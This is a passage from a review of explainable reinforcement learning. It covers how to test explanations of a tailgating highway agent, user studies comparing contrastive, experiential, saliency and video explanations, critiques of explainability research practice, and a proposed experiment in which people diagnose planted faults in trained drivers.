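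A more independent test is to change the driver's input in the simulator, for example by replacing each distance reading with one from another moment, and count how often the driver tailgates. The result could contradict the Shapley values even if they are correct, because the conditional approach can give credit to a sensor that the network does not use.

Changing the traffic instead of the readings can accidentally alter something else that matters, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For instance, moving the car in front further away may change which four vehicles appear in the observation.

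For a counterfactual policy, a low m doesn't prove that the new driver tailgates less, because the search adjusts the policy until m is low. The test is to run the new driver and count how often it tailgates. If m falls from 0.7 to 0.1 but the share of timesteps with tailgating falls only from 8% to 7%, the search has changed the driver's choices in the selected observations but barely reduced its tailgating overall.

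The description of the change also needs to be tested. If the explanation is that the driver must shift from FASTER to SLOWER when a car is close, one could build a hybrid driver that uses the new policy when a car is close and the original policy otherwise. If the hybrid tailgates as rarely as the new driver, the description covers the changes that reduced tailgating. If it tailgates more, some of the improvement came from changes that the description leaves out.

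### Do contrastive explanations help people?

Even a correct explanation may be hard to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether people understand an agent better when an explanation describes only how the agent differs from something familiar.

The study recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice, which left 51. Participants saw an agent at some position in a 20×20 maze and had to predict whether it would move up, down, left or right, or stay put. They had a decision tree of the agent's whole policy to help them. A *complete* tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A *contrastive* tree gave an action only where the agent differed from another player, Alice, and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as Alice. Participants had memorised Alice's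 rule beforehand: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant answered one question for each type of tree in each of four combinations of sizes:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Which was faster to use? | Which seemed easier? | Correct answers, complete and contrastive |
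|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.052) | Complete (p = 0.002) | 86% and 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete (p = 0.011) | 83% and 72% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.68) | No clear difference (p = 0.23) | 84% and 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete (p < 0.001) | No clear difference | 90% and 80% |

Complete trees did better on speed, perceived difficulty or both whenever they were no larger than the contrastive trees. Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were much smaller. No difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, and that contrastive trees might still do better if the complete tree were too large to follow.

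This is a better test than the 82-person survey about the grid-world agent, which recorded only preferences. However, it is not quite a test of contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, because Alice's rule was new to the participants, not something they already expected. The trees also described what the agent would do, not why. Still, the study is a good reason not to make people work out half of the comparison from memory, which is another reason to report both probabilities alongside a contrastive measure.

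Explanations that compare two courses of action did better in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The method trains an extra model alongside the agent for each source of reward, to estimate how strongly that source affects each situation. When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the program simulates both options and uses these models to compare them. For example, it might report that going down would take the agent close to dangerous blue obstacles and that going up seems safer.

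In the first of two user studies, 81 people predicted which way an agent would go around a small grid. Some objects were dangerous, but participants weren't told which. The researchers chose the dangerous objects after each person's first guess, so that the guess was always wrong and everyone had something to learn. These are the results for the next two guesses:

| What participants saw after each guess | Both guesses correct |
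|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average predicted return for each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of predicted returns | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Only the correct answer | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that, across two studies, people given their explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people given standard ones. In the first study, the advantage was statistically significant over seeing only the correct answer, but not over the other two explanations. The task also suited the method, because the explanations named the dangerous objects, while the other groups had to work them out. The second study used Crafter, a more complex survival game.

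The method also shows why correctness and usefulness need separate tests, since an explanation could help people predict the agent while misdescribing some of its decisions. The extra models are not part of the agent, and on the grid their combined estimates matched its choice of action only 72% of the time, although agreement was higher where the estimated influences were strong.

### Measuring performance instead of opinion

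Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings measure only what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. They want studies to measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour.

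For debugging, Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or work out what change to the situation would make it act differently. Each task has drawbacks. The next action is easy to check but may be easy to guess, and one action matters little in an episode with hundreds. Identifying a goal requires several agents with different, known rewards. Gyevnar and Towers still see value in ratings, partly because they can reveal whether people are overconfident. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action.

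In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people had to identify the goal from explanations of an agent's decisions, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
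|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training and what followed | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Description of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People felt they understood the video and the bare statement of the next action about equally well, but they were right nearly twice as often with the video, so ratings alone would have been badly misleading. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) makes a similar point about placebo explanations, which people might have rated just as highly in a survey as the explanations that improved their scores.

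The two explanations that covered more than the next action did best, which fits the argument for explaining patterns instead of single decisions. But the four explanations differed in many other ways, including whether they used video, text or images, so Towers and colleagues did not isolate the effect of what each one explained.

More explanation is not always better. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) found that combining two kinds of explanation was mentally demanding and, in some situations, led to worse predictions of the agent's next action than any other condition. But *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that its explanations improved both people's predictions and their ratings, so the two measures sometimes agree.

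### Do explanations change what practitioners do?

An explanation that helps people predict an agent's behaviour in a study may not help them fix an agent at work. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that people often generate them and then discard them. They blame researchers for inventing methods before deciding what the methods are for.

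One study used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve and only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation and 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work, yet 76% said the methods had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Neither survey measured how often an explanation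 changed a decision, so both are better evidence that the foundations are weak than that explanations rarely matter.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants welcomed explanations of an AI system's scheduling advice and spent more time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice participants accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

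Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers are less able to rely on trial and error than deep learning researchers were before they had a good theory, because explainability lacks clear measures of progress such as accuracy on benchmarks. Their checklist for new papers includes a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness to the model, a concrete use and an evaluation with the intended users. Behaviour measures help with the first two because they define what needs explaining and allow researchers to check whether a proposed cause changes it, but the other three require a working method.

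### An experiment on the highway

Rachum and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether explanations of behaviour improve people's understanding and decisions. Nobody has run the following experiment, which would compare these explanations with explanations of single actions.

The researchers would train four highway drivers that tailgate about equally often, each with a different planted fault:

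| Planted fault | Expected repair |
|---|---|
| The speed reward is too large | Reduce the speed reward |
| The observation leaves out other cars' speeds | Add the missing speeds |
| The training road was almost empty | Train in denser traffic |
| Training stopped too early | Train for longer |

They would then retrain each driver with each of the four repairs and count how often it tailgates afterwards. The correct answer for a driver is whichever repair reduces its tailgating most, even if they expected a different one.

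People with some experience of reinforcement learning would each diagnose one driver. All would watch the same clips of it tailgating, but chance would determine what else they saw:

- **Control group:** a text that only describes the clips.
- **Single-action group:** influence scores and Shapley values for six separate decisions in the clips.
- **Behaviour group:** influence scores and Shapley values for a tailgating measure that covers several hundred similar moments.

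All three texts should be about the same length. The explanations should also first pass the correctness tests described above. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that people can't use explanations of behaviour or that these particular explanations were false.

The main outcome is the share of participants who choose the correct repair, which would be 25% if they guessed. In a partly similar study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not and asked them to identify the causes of an agent's failures. The highway experiment would need more people, about 96 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 35% of the single-action group and 55% of the behaviour group chose correctly. Participants could also rate their confidence, to show whether an explanation makes them more certain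 without making them more accurate.

If the behaviour group did best, the likely reason would be that its explanations covered behaviours rather than single actions, because both explanation groups would use the same methods. If the single-action group did equally well, six well-chosen decisions would be enough to diagnose these faults, and the practical case for explaining behaviours would be much weaker.
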